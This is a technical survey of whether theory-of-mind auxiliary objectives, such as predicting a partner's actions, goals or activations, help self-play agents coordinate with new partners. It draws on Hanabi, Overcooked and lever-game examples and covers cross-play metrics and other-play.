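# Theory-of-mind auxiliary objectives in self-play agents, and whether they improve coordination with new partners

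## Self-play, cross-play and the idea of predicting a partner

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it play a game with copies of itself, or with a partner that trains alongside it. In cooperative games, this tends to produce agents that play very well with their training partners and poorly with anyone else. One proposed remedy is to train the agent both to earn points and to predict something about its partner, such as the partner's next move or current goal. Machine-learning researchers call an additional task like this an auxiliary objective. When the task is to predict another agent's behaviour, aims or beliefs, they often call the ability they hope it will instil "theory of mind", a term from psychology.

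### Cooperative games and self-play

The games in this research have two or more players, who all receive the same reward. At each time step, every player receives an observation, which may show only part of the game's state, and chooses an action. The combined actions move the game to a new state and produce the reward. Such a game is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

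A policy is the rule by which a player chooses. It takes what the player has seen and done so far and returns a probability for each available action. In most of this work a neural network computes those probabilities, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. For two players with policies π1 and π2, the quantity to maximise is the expected total reward:

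J(π1, π2) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here Rₜ is the shared reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest J. The learning process controls both players, using either one network for both or two networks that always train together.

Self-play has produced superhuman agents for chess, Go and poker, but it has trouble with cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example to show how the other player's mistakes can help a self-play agent in a zero-sum game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and picks a branch that guarantees it 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the agent gets 7. In the game with a shared reward,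 the agent picks the branch that pays 8 if the partner also plays perfectly. If the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible result. Even two good players can fail together if each has learned a different convention, meaning a pattern of play or signalling that works only if both follow it.

### Measuring play with an unfamiliar partner

The value J(π1, π2), for two policies that trained together, is the self-play score. To see how the same agent does with someone else, researchers run the training again from scratch, which gives a second pair, π1′ and π2′, and then swap partners. The cross-play score of the two runs is

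XP = ½ [ J(π1, π2′) + J(π1′, π2) ]

Averaging over both seatings matters because one player can move first or stand nearer the stove. With more than two runs, the scores form a square table, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual calculations. The diagonal cells hold each run's score with itself, and their mean is the method's average self-play score. The mean of all the other cells is its average cross-play score. The difference between the two means is the self-play/cross-play gap, and a large gap suggests that the agents rely on conventions peculiar to their own training run.

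The corresponding figure for a single agent is its mean cross-play score, averaged over every partner other than itself. *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023), the master's thesis that tests partner prediction most directly, calls this average the "other-play score". The term is easy to confuse with other-play, a training method that pairs an agent with copies of itself whose states and actions are labelled differently, for instance with the card colours shuffled.

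The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is hard to interpret without both scores. An agent that plays badly with everyone has a gap near zero, and a gap can widen because self-play improved while cross-play stayed the same. An agent may even score higher with stronger partners than with copies of itself.

Cross-play results also depend on which partners are used. In inter-seed cross-play, the partners are trained by the same method and differ only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the chance events of training. In inter-algorithm cross-play, the partners come from different training methods. Some tests fall between the two. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents per method, using four network designs with three seeds each, and paired agents within each method. They regard this as an easy screening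 test because, if agents from separate runs of one method cannot cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with agents trained by another method, let alone with people.

Passing the screening test is weaker evidence than failing it. Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents could coordinate across different implementations of the same method. They programmed other-play in 22 slightly different ways, as independent teams might, and trained eight seeds of each. They discarded the 11 versions that played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is no meaningful difference. The result covers only other-play in one card game, Yōkai, so it does not show how those agents would do with partners that learned by some other method.

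Results in the card game Hanabi are worse on that harder comparison, inter-algorithm cross-play. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) cites earlier work in which methods designed for unfamiliar partners did poorly when the partner was trained with a different algorithm. Ruhdorfer chose this test for the thesis on the grounds that different training methods produce agents that differ far more from one another, which makes it harder and more realistic. The easier test, inter-seed cross-play, no longer distinguishes between good methods as well as it did. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent methods reach nearly perfect inter-seed cross-play in Hanabi, but that three leading ones still show persistent gaps when trained and tested in Yōkai.

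### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Zero-shot coordination means playing well with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. Hu and colleagues framed it as a problem for designers. For example, several firms might build self-driving cars that will meet on the road in situations nobody has planned for. The firms cannot agree on each manoeuvre beforehand, but they could agree on a training method, and they need one that leads separately built cars to cooperate. In this strict version, the partner has also been prepared for meeting strangers. Others, such as Ruhdorfer, use the term more loosely for any first meeting with a new partner, including a human one.

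Ad hoc teamwork allows the agent to learn about its partner during play. A standard example is a robot that joins an existing football team and has to learn what its teammates can do and how they play. The partners may be of any kind and need not have trained to play with newcomers. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed a test of this sort. The agent receives ten sample games that its future teammates played among themselves, then plays one game with them, and the testers wipe its memory before the next trial. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* argues for something similar, because it seems unreasonable to expect any one Hanabi algorithm to do well immediately with every expert partner.

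The distinction between the two settings is not sharp. A zero-shot agent's policy is fixed in that its network no longer changes, but a network with memory can use the history of the game so far. It may respond differently to a partner who has spent the last minute fetching tomatoes than to one who has been fetching onions. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, gave their agents memory for this purpose. Partner prediction seems most likely to help here, since an agent that can tell early on what its partner is trying to do can use that information to adapt.

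### Auxiliary objectives and "theory of mind"

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the agent's play improves. An auxiliary objective adds a second loss for errors on some prediction task:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × prediction loss

The weight λ sets how much the prediction counts. The agent earns no points in the game for predicting correctly. The hope is that, because the same network both predicts and acts, it will learn to represent features of the situation that also help it act. Ruhdorfer cites precedents that involve no partner. Lample and Chaplot had agents in first-person shooter games detect whether an enemy was in sight, and found that this improved the agents' play. Mirowski and colleagues had agents predict depth while navigating mazes.

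Partner prediction applies the same technique to another agent. In people, theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by reasoning about their perspectives, beliefs and intentions. Bard and colleagues give the example of a driver who comes up behind a row of stopped cars, cannot see the road ahead, and infers from the other drivers' behaviour that a pedestrian is crossing. The term has a much weaker meaning in machine learning. Ruhdorfer applies it to any agent that reasons about the actions, goals or mental states of others, and tests three prediction targets: the partner's next action, the next game event the partner will cause (such as picking up a tomato), and the activations inside the partner's network. Ruhdorfer does not argue in the thesis that any of these correctly describes an artificial agent's mental state. A network that predicts them well has learned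 a statistical regularity in its partner's behaviour, and the term as used here does not imply human-like understanding.

Hidden-state prediction is closely related to predicting a partner, but the agent predicts a fact about the game that it cannot see, such as whether one of its own cards is safe to play. The partner's behaviour may be good evidence for the answer, but the cards determine it.

### Hanabi

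Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which everyone sees the other players' cards and nobody sees their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it places, for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player does one of the following:

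- gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and costs one of the team's eight information tokens
- discards a card, which recovers a token
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit on a stack

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play. Good teams therefore infer more from a hint than it literally conveys. Suppose a player holds a red 1 that can be played now, and the partner says only that the card is red. The rules guarantee that the card is red, whatever the partner's habits are, and this is called the hint's grounded information. But the player may also reason that nobody would use a hint token on that card unless it was playable, and play it. That inference is sound only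 if the partner gives hints that way. Agents that train together can settle on far more arbitrary codes. Carroll and colleagues mention a pair that used a "red" or "yellow" hint to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would guess.

Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but many researchers, including Hu and colleagues, let it keep the points it had already earned. This difference affects comparisons between papers.

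### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a research version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks work in a small kitchen laid out on a grid. In its basic form, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it is facing. A game usually lasts 400 steps.

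In Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen, including the contents of the pots and the other cook's position, but an agent doesn't know what its partner will do next. The game therefore has no equivalent of Hanabi's hidden cards for an agent to predict.

One of Ruhdorfer's two kitchen layouts, Asymmetric Advantages, is a simple onion-only kitchen in which each cook is better placed for part of the work. The left cook has a shorter route from the pots to a serving counter, and the right cook has easier access to onions. The obvious plan is for the left cook to deliver and the right cook to fill the pots. The layout tests whether agents find this division of labour and whether they can abandon it when a partner does not do its share.

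Many Orders, which Yu and colleagues introduced, is a tighter kitchen with onions, tomatoes and three pots, the middle one within easy reach of both cooks. There are three recipes: all onion, all tomato, and one onion with two tomatoes. The cooks have to agree on a recipe as they go, without talking or getting in each other's way. A pot with one onion and one tomato can still become a valid soup, but a second onion ruins it. Using the middle pot also helps. Yu and colleagues paired four kinds of agent with human players on this layout. The agent that used the middle pot most took 5.6 soups a game from it, against about two or fewer for the others, and also had the highest average score, 383 against 317 to 324.

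### Two questions

In Overcooked, Ruhdorfer found that partner prediction raised self-play scores and lowered mean cross-play scores on both layouts. But in Hanabi, the hidden-card task that Hu and colleagues tested raised cross-play scores a great deal and self-play scores slightly. Does partner prediction raise cross-play scores, and if it does so only sometimes, what does that depend on? And how can adding only partner prediction to an agent's training raise its self-play score while lowering its cross-play scores?

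## How partner prediction is added to a reinforcement-learning agent

To add partner prediction to an agent, a designer must decide what the agent should predict and where the correct answers will come from. In a game with hidden information, the answers are often easy to find. If one player holds a secret order, the game program has that order in memory and can compare another player's prediction with it. Overcooked has no secrets of this kind, and nothing inside a cook's network is labeled as a belief or an intention, so Ruhdorfer built the answers from what the training program can record while two agents play.

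### Prediction targets and labels

A label is the correct answer for a training example. Each of Ruhdorfer's three targets (the partner's next action, its next game event and its network's activations) needs its own kind of label. For activations, the label is the list of numbers that one layer of the partner's network produces at that moment.

Ruhdorfer compares the action label to revealed preference in economics, the idea that people's choices show what they want. The event label, which Ruhdorfer calls a "strategic goal", is closer to how people usually think about each other, because they notice that someone is going to fetch a tomato but pay little attention to each step. Activations are the least human target, since people don't predict which of each other's neurons will fire. But activations are the most direct record of the partner's internal state, and the training program has full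 access to them.

Predicting activations also comes closest to an earlier definition of theory of mind. Ruhdorfer reports that *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) counts an agent as having theory of mind if it can estimate the internal state another agent has built up during the game. In the paper's environment, SymmToM, every agent can speak, listen, see the others and move freely, whereas most earlier work used fixed roles, such as speaker and listener, or made one agent a passive observer. Sclar and colleagues designed the task so that agents would need theory of mind to do it well.

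In Ruhdorfer's design, the program works out the labels after each game ends. For actions and activations, it looks up what it recorded at each step. For events, it searches forward from each step to the next event that the partner caused. Nobody has to annotate anything by hand. Ruhdorfer gives the example of a cook who takes three steps to the right and then picks up a tomato. The other cook's network would train on these labels:

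| Step | Partner's action | Partner's next game event | Partner's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | picks up a tomato | α₀ |
| 1 | right | picks up a tomato | α₁ |
| 2 | right | picks up a tomato | α₂ |
| 3 | interact | picks up a tomato | α₃ |

Each α stands for a list of numbers. The action label belongs to the current step, but the agent still has to predict it because both cooks choose their moves at the same time. The event label stays the same for the whole walk, so an agent that gets it right at step 0 has predicted an event three steps ahead.

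An event label records what the partner did next, which may differ from what it set out to do, so "strategic goal" is an imprecise name for the target. Suppose the partner is walking towards the tomatoes, finds the other cook in the way and picks up an onion instead. Every step of that walk then has the label "picks up an onion", including the steps towards the tomatoes.

### The combined loss

Ruhdorfer's agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that judges each action against the reward the agent expected and limits how far any one update can move the policy. Ruhdorfer adds the three prediction losses to the PPO loss:

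L = L_PPO + λₐLₐ + λ_g L_g + λₙLₙ

Lₐ is the loss for predicting the partner's action, L_g for its next game event, and Lₙ for its activations. Each loss has a weight λ of 0.1, and setting a weight to zero removes that prediction task. Ruhdorfer trained agents to predict events alone, events and actions, or all three targets.

Actions and events are choices from a list, so the network gives a probability to every item and the loss is cross-entropy. When there is one correct answer, cross-entropy is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gave to that answer. If the network gives "right" a probability of 0.7 at step 0 of the walk to the tomatoes, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, which adds 0.036 to the total once it is multiplied by λₐ. A network that had learned nothing and gave each of the six actions the same probability would have a loss of 1.79. The loss can be even higher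 when the network predicts the wrong action. If it predicts a fourth step to the right at step 3 and gives the correct action, "interact", a probability of only 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

Activations are continuous numbers, so their loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual values. The size of this loss depends on how large the activations are. Equal weights of 0.1 therefore do not guarantee that the three tasks influence the network equally.

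PPO also trains a second network, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Ruhdorfer left that network's training unchanged, so the prediction losses affect only the network that chooses actions.

### How the prediction reaches the action

That network begins with a convolutional encoder, a set of layers that scan the kitchen grid for local patterns and turn it into a list of 64 numbers. A recurrent layer then combines this list with a memory of up to 100 earlier steps. The result, x, summarises the kitchen's current state and recent history. An ordinary self-play agent chooses its action directly from x.

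The predicting agent has some extra layers, which turn x into another list of numbers, m. Ruhdorfer calls m the mental state embedding. It feeds both the predictions and the agent's own choice of action:

m = FC(LN(FC(x)))

P(own action) ∝ exp(FC(x ‖ m))

P(partner's action) ∝ exp(FCₐ(m))

Each FC is a layer with its own adjustable weights, LN rescales the numbers to a standard range, and ‖ joins the two lists end to end. The layers that predict the partner's next event and activations also take m as input.

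When the agent mispredicts its partner, training adjusts the prediction layer, the layers that produce m, and the recurrent layer and encoder that feed them. The action layer receives m directly, so the agent can also choose its moves using any information in m that helps predict the partner.

The agent does not use the predictions themselves to choose actions. If the network gives "picks up a tomato" a probability of 0.9, that number is used only to compute the loss. Because the action layer uses m, reinforcement learning also adjusts m, which can therefore hold information unrelated to the partner. The action layer can even learn to give m almost no weight, so an agent can predict its partner accurately while barely using that information to choose its own actions.

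### Updating one agent at a time

Ruhdorfer trains two separate networks, each of which predicts the other. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The two agents play a batch of games, and the program records their observations, actions, rewards and activations.
2. After each game, the program works out the labels and adds them to the record.
3. With a probability of 0.2, the program changes which of the two agents is learning.
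4. The learning agent's network trains on the batch with the combined loss. The other network stays as it is.

On average, one agent learns for five rounds before the other takes over. Ruhdorfer adopted this schedule because the labels come from the partner's behaviour. If the partner is learning too, its behaviour changes from round to round, so predictions that were right for one batch may be wrong for the next. This problem probably affects activations most, because training can rearrange the numbers inside a network without changing the agent's behaviour much.

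Ruhdorfer's claim that most learning algorithms could not converge if both agents changed at once seems too strong. Ordinary self-play often updates both players together, and at least one later method has trained a whole team at once while its members predicted each other. Updating the agents in turns makes the prediction task steadier, but it may not be essential.

Each λ is also zero for the first ten epochs of training, so the prediction losses have no effect during that time. Ruhdorfer saw no use in predicting a partner that cannot yet play. If a partner picks among its six actions at random, for example, no network can predict those actions with an average cross-entropy below 1.79, and it would learn nothing useful from training on those predictions.

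The extra layers and the schedule complicate comparisons with ordinary self-play. The ordinary agent has no m, and Ruhdorfer lists updating one agent at a time among the method's differences from standard self-play. If the two kinds of agent score differently, the larger network or the alternating updates could explain some of the difference. A fairer control would have the same layers and schedule, with every λ kept at zero. Comparisons among the predicting agents are easier to interpret because these agents share both features and differ only in what they predict.

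### Predicting teammates' movements and rewards

*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents BEPAL, a method that uses prediction as an extra loss. Each agent has a recurrent network whose memory feeds the choice of action. A separate branch uses the same memory to predict how every agent will move and how much reward each will go on to receive. As a control, the researchers removed the prediction losses. This didn't change the layers that choose actions, because the action layer takes no input from the prediction branch.

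The agents were tested in a football simulator, where three attackers, each able to see only part of the pitch, tried to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. The attackers scored in 83.64% of attempts with both prediction tasks and in 8.35% with neither. Predicting movement mattered more than predicting reward, since success fell to 19.14% without movement prediction but only to 72.97% without reward prediction. The pattern was similar when five agents searched a grid with obstacles for a stationary target. They took 22.21 steps on average with both tasks and 39.37 with neither. The limit appears to have been 40 steps, so the agents without prediction tasks almost always used up the time.

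Agents that predicted more accurately also tended to play better, but the strength of this correlation was a poor guide to which prediction task to add. The correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.55 for reward prediction and 0.41 for movement prediction, even though predicting movement helped much more. Huang and colleagues suggest that reward prediction largely repeats a task the agent already has, because reinforcement learning trains it to estimate its own future reward.

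These effects are large, but they all come from teams that trained together, with every agent running a copy of the same network. The transfer test put the same teams on a larger map. Agents trained on a 12-by-12 grid took 54.62 steps on a 20-by-20 grid, slightly fewer than the 55.23 taken by agents trained on the 20-by-20 grid.

BEPAL agents may also have trouble with unfamiliar partners because they communicate by sending each other the contents of their memory. The prediction losses shape that memory, and therefore the messages. An agent from another training run would probably store the same information as a different pattern of numbers, which its new teammates could not decode.

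Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) describe a related method, LIAM, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. LIAM trains part of an agent's network to reconstruct other agents' observations and actions from only the agent's own.

### Prediction as a reward

An agent can also earn reward for predicting well. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add the prediction to the game score:

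r = r_task + λ r_tom

Here r_tom is the negative of the agent's error in predicting the other agents' beliefs, so smaller errors mean more reward. An auxiliary loss trains the network to make better predictions in whatever situations come up, while this reward also encourages the agent to seek out situations in which the others are easy to predict, for example by watching them more closely or by acting so that their beliefs become more predictable.

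The program must be able to read the agents' beliefs, so Oguntola and colleagues add a layer to each network and train it to predict certain facts about the game. This is hidden-state prediction, like the card-prediction task in Hanabi. The layer learns only from the true answers, not from the game reward, so an agent cannot increase its reward by adopting false beliefs that are easy to guess.

The test game has two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two "good" agents score by getting close to the target while keeping an adversary away from it. The adversary has to work out which landmark is the target by watching them. The researchers compared four arrangements, with five random seeds each:

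| Hidden-state prediction | Reward for predicting beliefs | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | nobody | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| everyone | nobody | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| everyone | good agents | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| everyone | adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Whichever side received the extra reward did better, and its opponents did worse. These results are only partly evidence about cooperation, because the good agents gain when the adversary ends up far from the target. Their higher scores may reflect better deception as well as better teamwork. In some games, the good agents that received the reward swapped landmarks with each other, a behavior not observed in good agents without it. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary.

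All the scores come from agents that trained in the same run. The researchers point out that the agents don't need access to each other's beliefs after training, so they could play with people or with agents trained differently. But the researchers report no test of how well the agents would do with such partners.

### Using prediction to infer a partner's secret

In *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2021) tested agents with partners from another training run. Ruhdorfer took the idea of updating one agent at a time from their work but mistakenly describes them as interested only in self-play performance.

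One of the two games is about cooking, though it is much simpler than Overcooked. A chef and an assistant both see a menu of four dishes, and only the chef knows which one to make. They take turns adding ingredients, starting with the chef. A wrong ingredient loses the game. The players cannot talk, so the assistant has to infer the dish from the chef's choices.

The agents do this with a formula. For each dish ω, the assistant holds a probability b(ω) that the chef has been told to make it. After seeing the chef's action a in situation s, the assistant updates that probability:

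new b(ω) ∝ π̂(a | s, ω) × old b(ω)

The term π̂(a | s, ω) is the assistant's prediction of how likely the chef would be to take action a in state s if the dish were ω. Suppose only the third dish on the menu contains ingredient 3, and the chef opens with ingredient 3. A well-trained assistant gives that move almost no probability under the other three dishes, so nearly all of its belief shifts to the third. The chef opens this way in a sample game in Yuan and colleagues' paper.

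Each agent also predicts what its partner will come to believe. The chef estimates how each possible ingredient would change the assistant's belief about the dish, and uses this estimate to help choose one. If two ingredients are equally correct, the chef has reason to pick the one that makes the dish easier for the assistant to identify. So that they can learn to make this prediction, the agents share a simplified version of their beliefs during training. They also reveal their secrets after each training game. They do neither during testing.

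This method derives the agent's belief from the predicted actions and uses that belief to value each move. In Ruhdorfer's design, by contrast, the agent could ignore everything it learned from the prediction task. Because this method makes partner prediction part of the decision, its results are only indirect evidence about an auxiliary loss.

In the other game, which is about scheduling, each player has a private timetable with eight slots. The players must find a slot that both have free, or correctly say that there is none. They can tell each other about busy periods, with a small penalty for each message.

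For each game, the researchers trained pairs of agents from different random starting points and then swapped the partners. This is inter-seed cross-play. They did the same with several existing methods, including BAD and COMA, two ways of training a team with some central coordination. The table gives the percentage of games won:

| Method | Cooking, trained together | Cooking, swapped | Scheduling, trained together | Scheduling, swapped |
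|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.2 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 70.3 |
| Without the prediction of the partner's belief | – | 88.0 | – | 61.2 |
| BAD | 95.5 | 38.0 | 78.3 | 46.9 |
| COMA | 90.0 | 43.9 | 94.9 | 52.3 |

In the cooking game, the full method lost less than three percentage points when the partners changed. BAD did slightly better with its own partner but lost more than 57 points with new ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the codes the agents develop. BAD can assign an arbitrary meaning to each action, which works only within the pair that learned it. The full method's agents can signal a dish with an ingredient found only in that dish, which any partner who knows the menu can interpret.

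Performance on the scheduling task carried over less well to new partners. The full method still did best after the swap, but its score fell by about 24 points. There are only 256 possible timetables, and Yuan and colleagues think agents learned to recognise their own partner's habits for particular timetables.

The table does not show how much of the advantage comes from predicting the partner, because the full method differs from BAD and COMA in many ways. The comparison with a reduced version isolates one prediction, the estimate of the partner's belief, which the reduced version replaces with the output of a recurrent network. With swapped partners, the full method scored about 4.6 points higher than the reduced version in cooking and 9.1 points higher in scheduling. The reduced version still predicts the partner's actions and uses them to infer the partner's secret. Yuan and colleagues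 do not report how the reduced version scored with the partners it trained with, so we cannot tell whether the estimate narrowed the gap between familiar and new partners or improved play with both.

### How much of the evidence involves new partners

Huang, Oguntola, Yuan and their colleagues all report that predicting other agents improved performance. Huang's and Oguntola's teams tested only agents that had trained together, so their results do not show whether prediction helps with a new partner. Yuan's team found that prediction helped with new partners, but those partners had learned by the same method. Ruhdorfer tested agents in Overcooked with partners trained in a different way, and the predicting agents mostly scored lower than ordinary self-play agents did.

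An agent with memory may also learn to model its partner without any prediction loss. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues looked for signs of this in a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They trained Overcooked agents with five populations of partners. Then they replaced the partner halfway through a game and measured how much the score fell compared with games in which the partner stayed. A large fall suggests that the agent had adapted to the first partner and was slow to adjust to the second.

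Agents that showed a larger fall tended to do better with partners they had never met, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Agents trained with the population made by Yu and colleagues' method had the largest fall and the best scores with new partners, while those trained with the population whose behaviour varied most had the smallest fall and the worst scores. But five populations are too few to establish a trend, and the population of ordinary self-play partners fits it badly, since agents trained with it had the second-largest fall but the second-worst scores. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest making partner modelling an explicit training target, but they did not train any agents that way.

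## Why agents that play well with themselves fail with others

When an agent scores well with its training partner and badly with a new one, the cause can't be determined from the scores alone. The two agents may have learned different, equally good solutions, or they may use the same signal to mean different things. One may have led the other into a situation it never practised. They may also have misjudged how much they were reasoning about each other. Several of these problems can occur in the same game, but they have different remedies, and predicting the training partner more accurately does little to fix most of them.

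### Equally good solutions

Hu and colleagues illustrate the simplest problem with a lever game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff. Otherwise, they get nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9.

A self-play agent and its partner settle on one of the nine better levers, say the fourth, and earn 1.0 every time. A second pair that trains separately is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so agents from the two pairs match with probability 1/9, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that both can single out without agreeing on anything beforehand. But self-play doesn't lead agents to it, because a pair that trains together can always get 1.0.

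Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, does choose the 0.9 lever. The method begins with the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the 1.0 levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1.0 lever with the 0.9 lever isn't, because the payoffs change. In Hanabi, any reordering of the five colours is a symmetry, which makes 120 in all. Let Φ be the set of symmetries, and let φ(π) be the policy that plays as π would after the relabelling. Other-play then looks for the policies that achieve

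max E[ J(π1, φ(π2)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

Ordinary self-play maximises J(π1, π2) without relabelling. In other-play, the program draws a new relabelling for each player at the start of every game, so two Hanabi players may see the same card as different colours.

The effect on the lever game is easy to calculate. Suppose each player chooses the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pulls a favourite among the nine. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, but it turns the partner's favourite into a random one of the nine. The expected payoff is

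0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

In the lever game, two agents each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1.0 each and the tenth is worth 0.9. New partners have no way to agree on one of the nine, so choosing among them at random gives an expected score of 0.11. If both always choose the tenth, they score 0.9, and no mix of the two strategies does better. Hu and colleagues trained self-play and other-play agents from 30 random seeds. The self-play agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, while the other-play agents scored 0.9 with both.

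The proof that other-play is the best choice for strangers relies on two facts. Relabelling both players in the same way cannot change their score, so J(π1, π2) = J(φ(π1), φ(π2)). And combining one fixed relabelling with every member of Φ just gives Φ again, in a different order. It follows that

E[ J(π1, φ(π2)) ] = E[ J(φ₁(π1), φ₁φ₂(π2)) ] = E[ J(φ₁(π1), φ₂(π2)) ]

The first step relabels both players by the same random φ₁. The second replaces the combination φ₁φ₂ with a single random relabelling, so each player ends up with its own relabelling, drawn independently of the other's. The same is true of two designers who have agreed on a training method but not on any labels. Nothing in the game distinguishes one 1.0 lever from another, so their method must be equally likely to produce each relabelled version of a policy. Other-play finds the policy with the highest score under that condition.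 Hu and colleagues conclude that no other method would give the two designers a higher expected score, and that neither could gain by switching methods alone.

Other-play requires the designer to know a game's symmetries in advance. These are obvious for the colours in Hanabi but less so elsewhere. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) applied other-play to cooking games but could not define one set of symmetries for every kitchen, so they had to decide separately for their own layouts which ingredients to interchange.

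Other-play also permits arbitrary conventions that the relabelling doesn't affect. Hu and colleagues shuffled only the colours in Hanabi, and one of their other-play agents learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is the same for every colour, so shuffling the colours doesn't discourage it.

The proof assumes a game without meaningful labels, but in practice players often share some. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs for a lever game in which one lever had a payoff of 1.01 and another was marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if every model had chosen it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Labels helped more in a small signalling game, where the models independently matched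 letters with numbers in their usual order and reached nearly perfect cross-play scores.

Partner prediction cannot solve the lever game. After self-play, an agent can already predict its training partner's choice with certainty, so its prediction loss can fall to zero while its expected payoff with a stranger stays at 0.11. The agent would need to know how strangers choose, which it cannot learn from its training partner's choice.

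### Private signals

Players in the lever game only have to make the same choice. In Hanabi, they also have to interpret each other's hints, and two self-play agents from separate training runs can assign opposite meanings to the same hint.

To see what their agents' hints meant, Hu and colleagues recorded how each agent responded to each hint over 1,000 self-play games. They compared the self-play agent that had the best cross-play score with its worst partner. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card". When the first agent gives this hint to prompt a discard, its partner plays a card instead, which may lose the team a life. Other-play discourages codes tied to a particular colour, and it raised cross-play scores in Hanabi considerably.

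Agents can have incompatible codes and still get good cross-play scores. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents, mixing partners within each population. The agents averaged about 23.5 points with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other. The cross-play scores held up only because the agents seldom gave colour hints, which the two populations used in very different ways.

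Conventions are also useful, and good human players depend on them. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures this dependence in Hanabi with the convention gap, which is the average predicted failure rate of played cards minus the actual rate. The prediction for each card is the exact probability that it will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If the predicted failure rate for a player's cards is 30% but only 5% fail, the gap is 25 percentage points.

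In 425 games between human players, the gap was 26.2 points. Fukushima and Puphal compared these players with agents trained by off-belief learning, a method in which level-1 agents take hints literally and agents at later levels read more into them. The agents' gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. People and agents differed most on hints that pointed to a card other than the one they touched. When a card was played just after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level-5 agents. The human players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so even strangers there can expect to share many of them.

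A positive gap can arise without a convention, for example when a partner simply tends to hint at playable cards. Fukushima and Puphal therefore prevented level-5 agents from making several kinds of play with large gaps, and compared the loss in score with the loss from blocking equally frequent plays at random. Relative to the random comparison, blocking the kinds one at a time lowered scores by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking them all together lowered scores by 1.84. When only one kind was blocked, the agents partly made up for it in other situations. This suggests that an agent's conventions can support one another, which makes them hard to remove individually.

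Hayler and colleagues used a simpler game to show why agents adopt private signals even when a safer option exists. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

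Suppose Alice uses the light and Bob always guesses. If q is the probability that he interprets the signal as she intends, the light is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Removing the wall is worth 5 with any sensible Bob, so the light is the better choice only when q is above 0.75. A pair that trains together can reach q = 1 with either code, so it has reason to use the light and avoid the penalty for removing the wall. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, q is 0.5 and the light is worth 0 on average.

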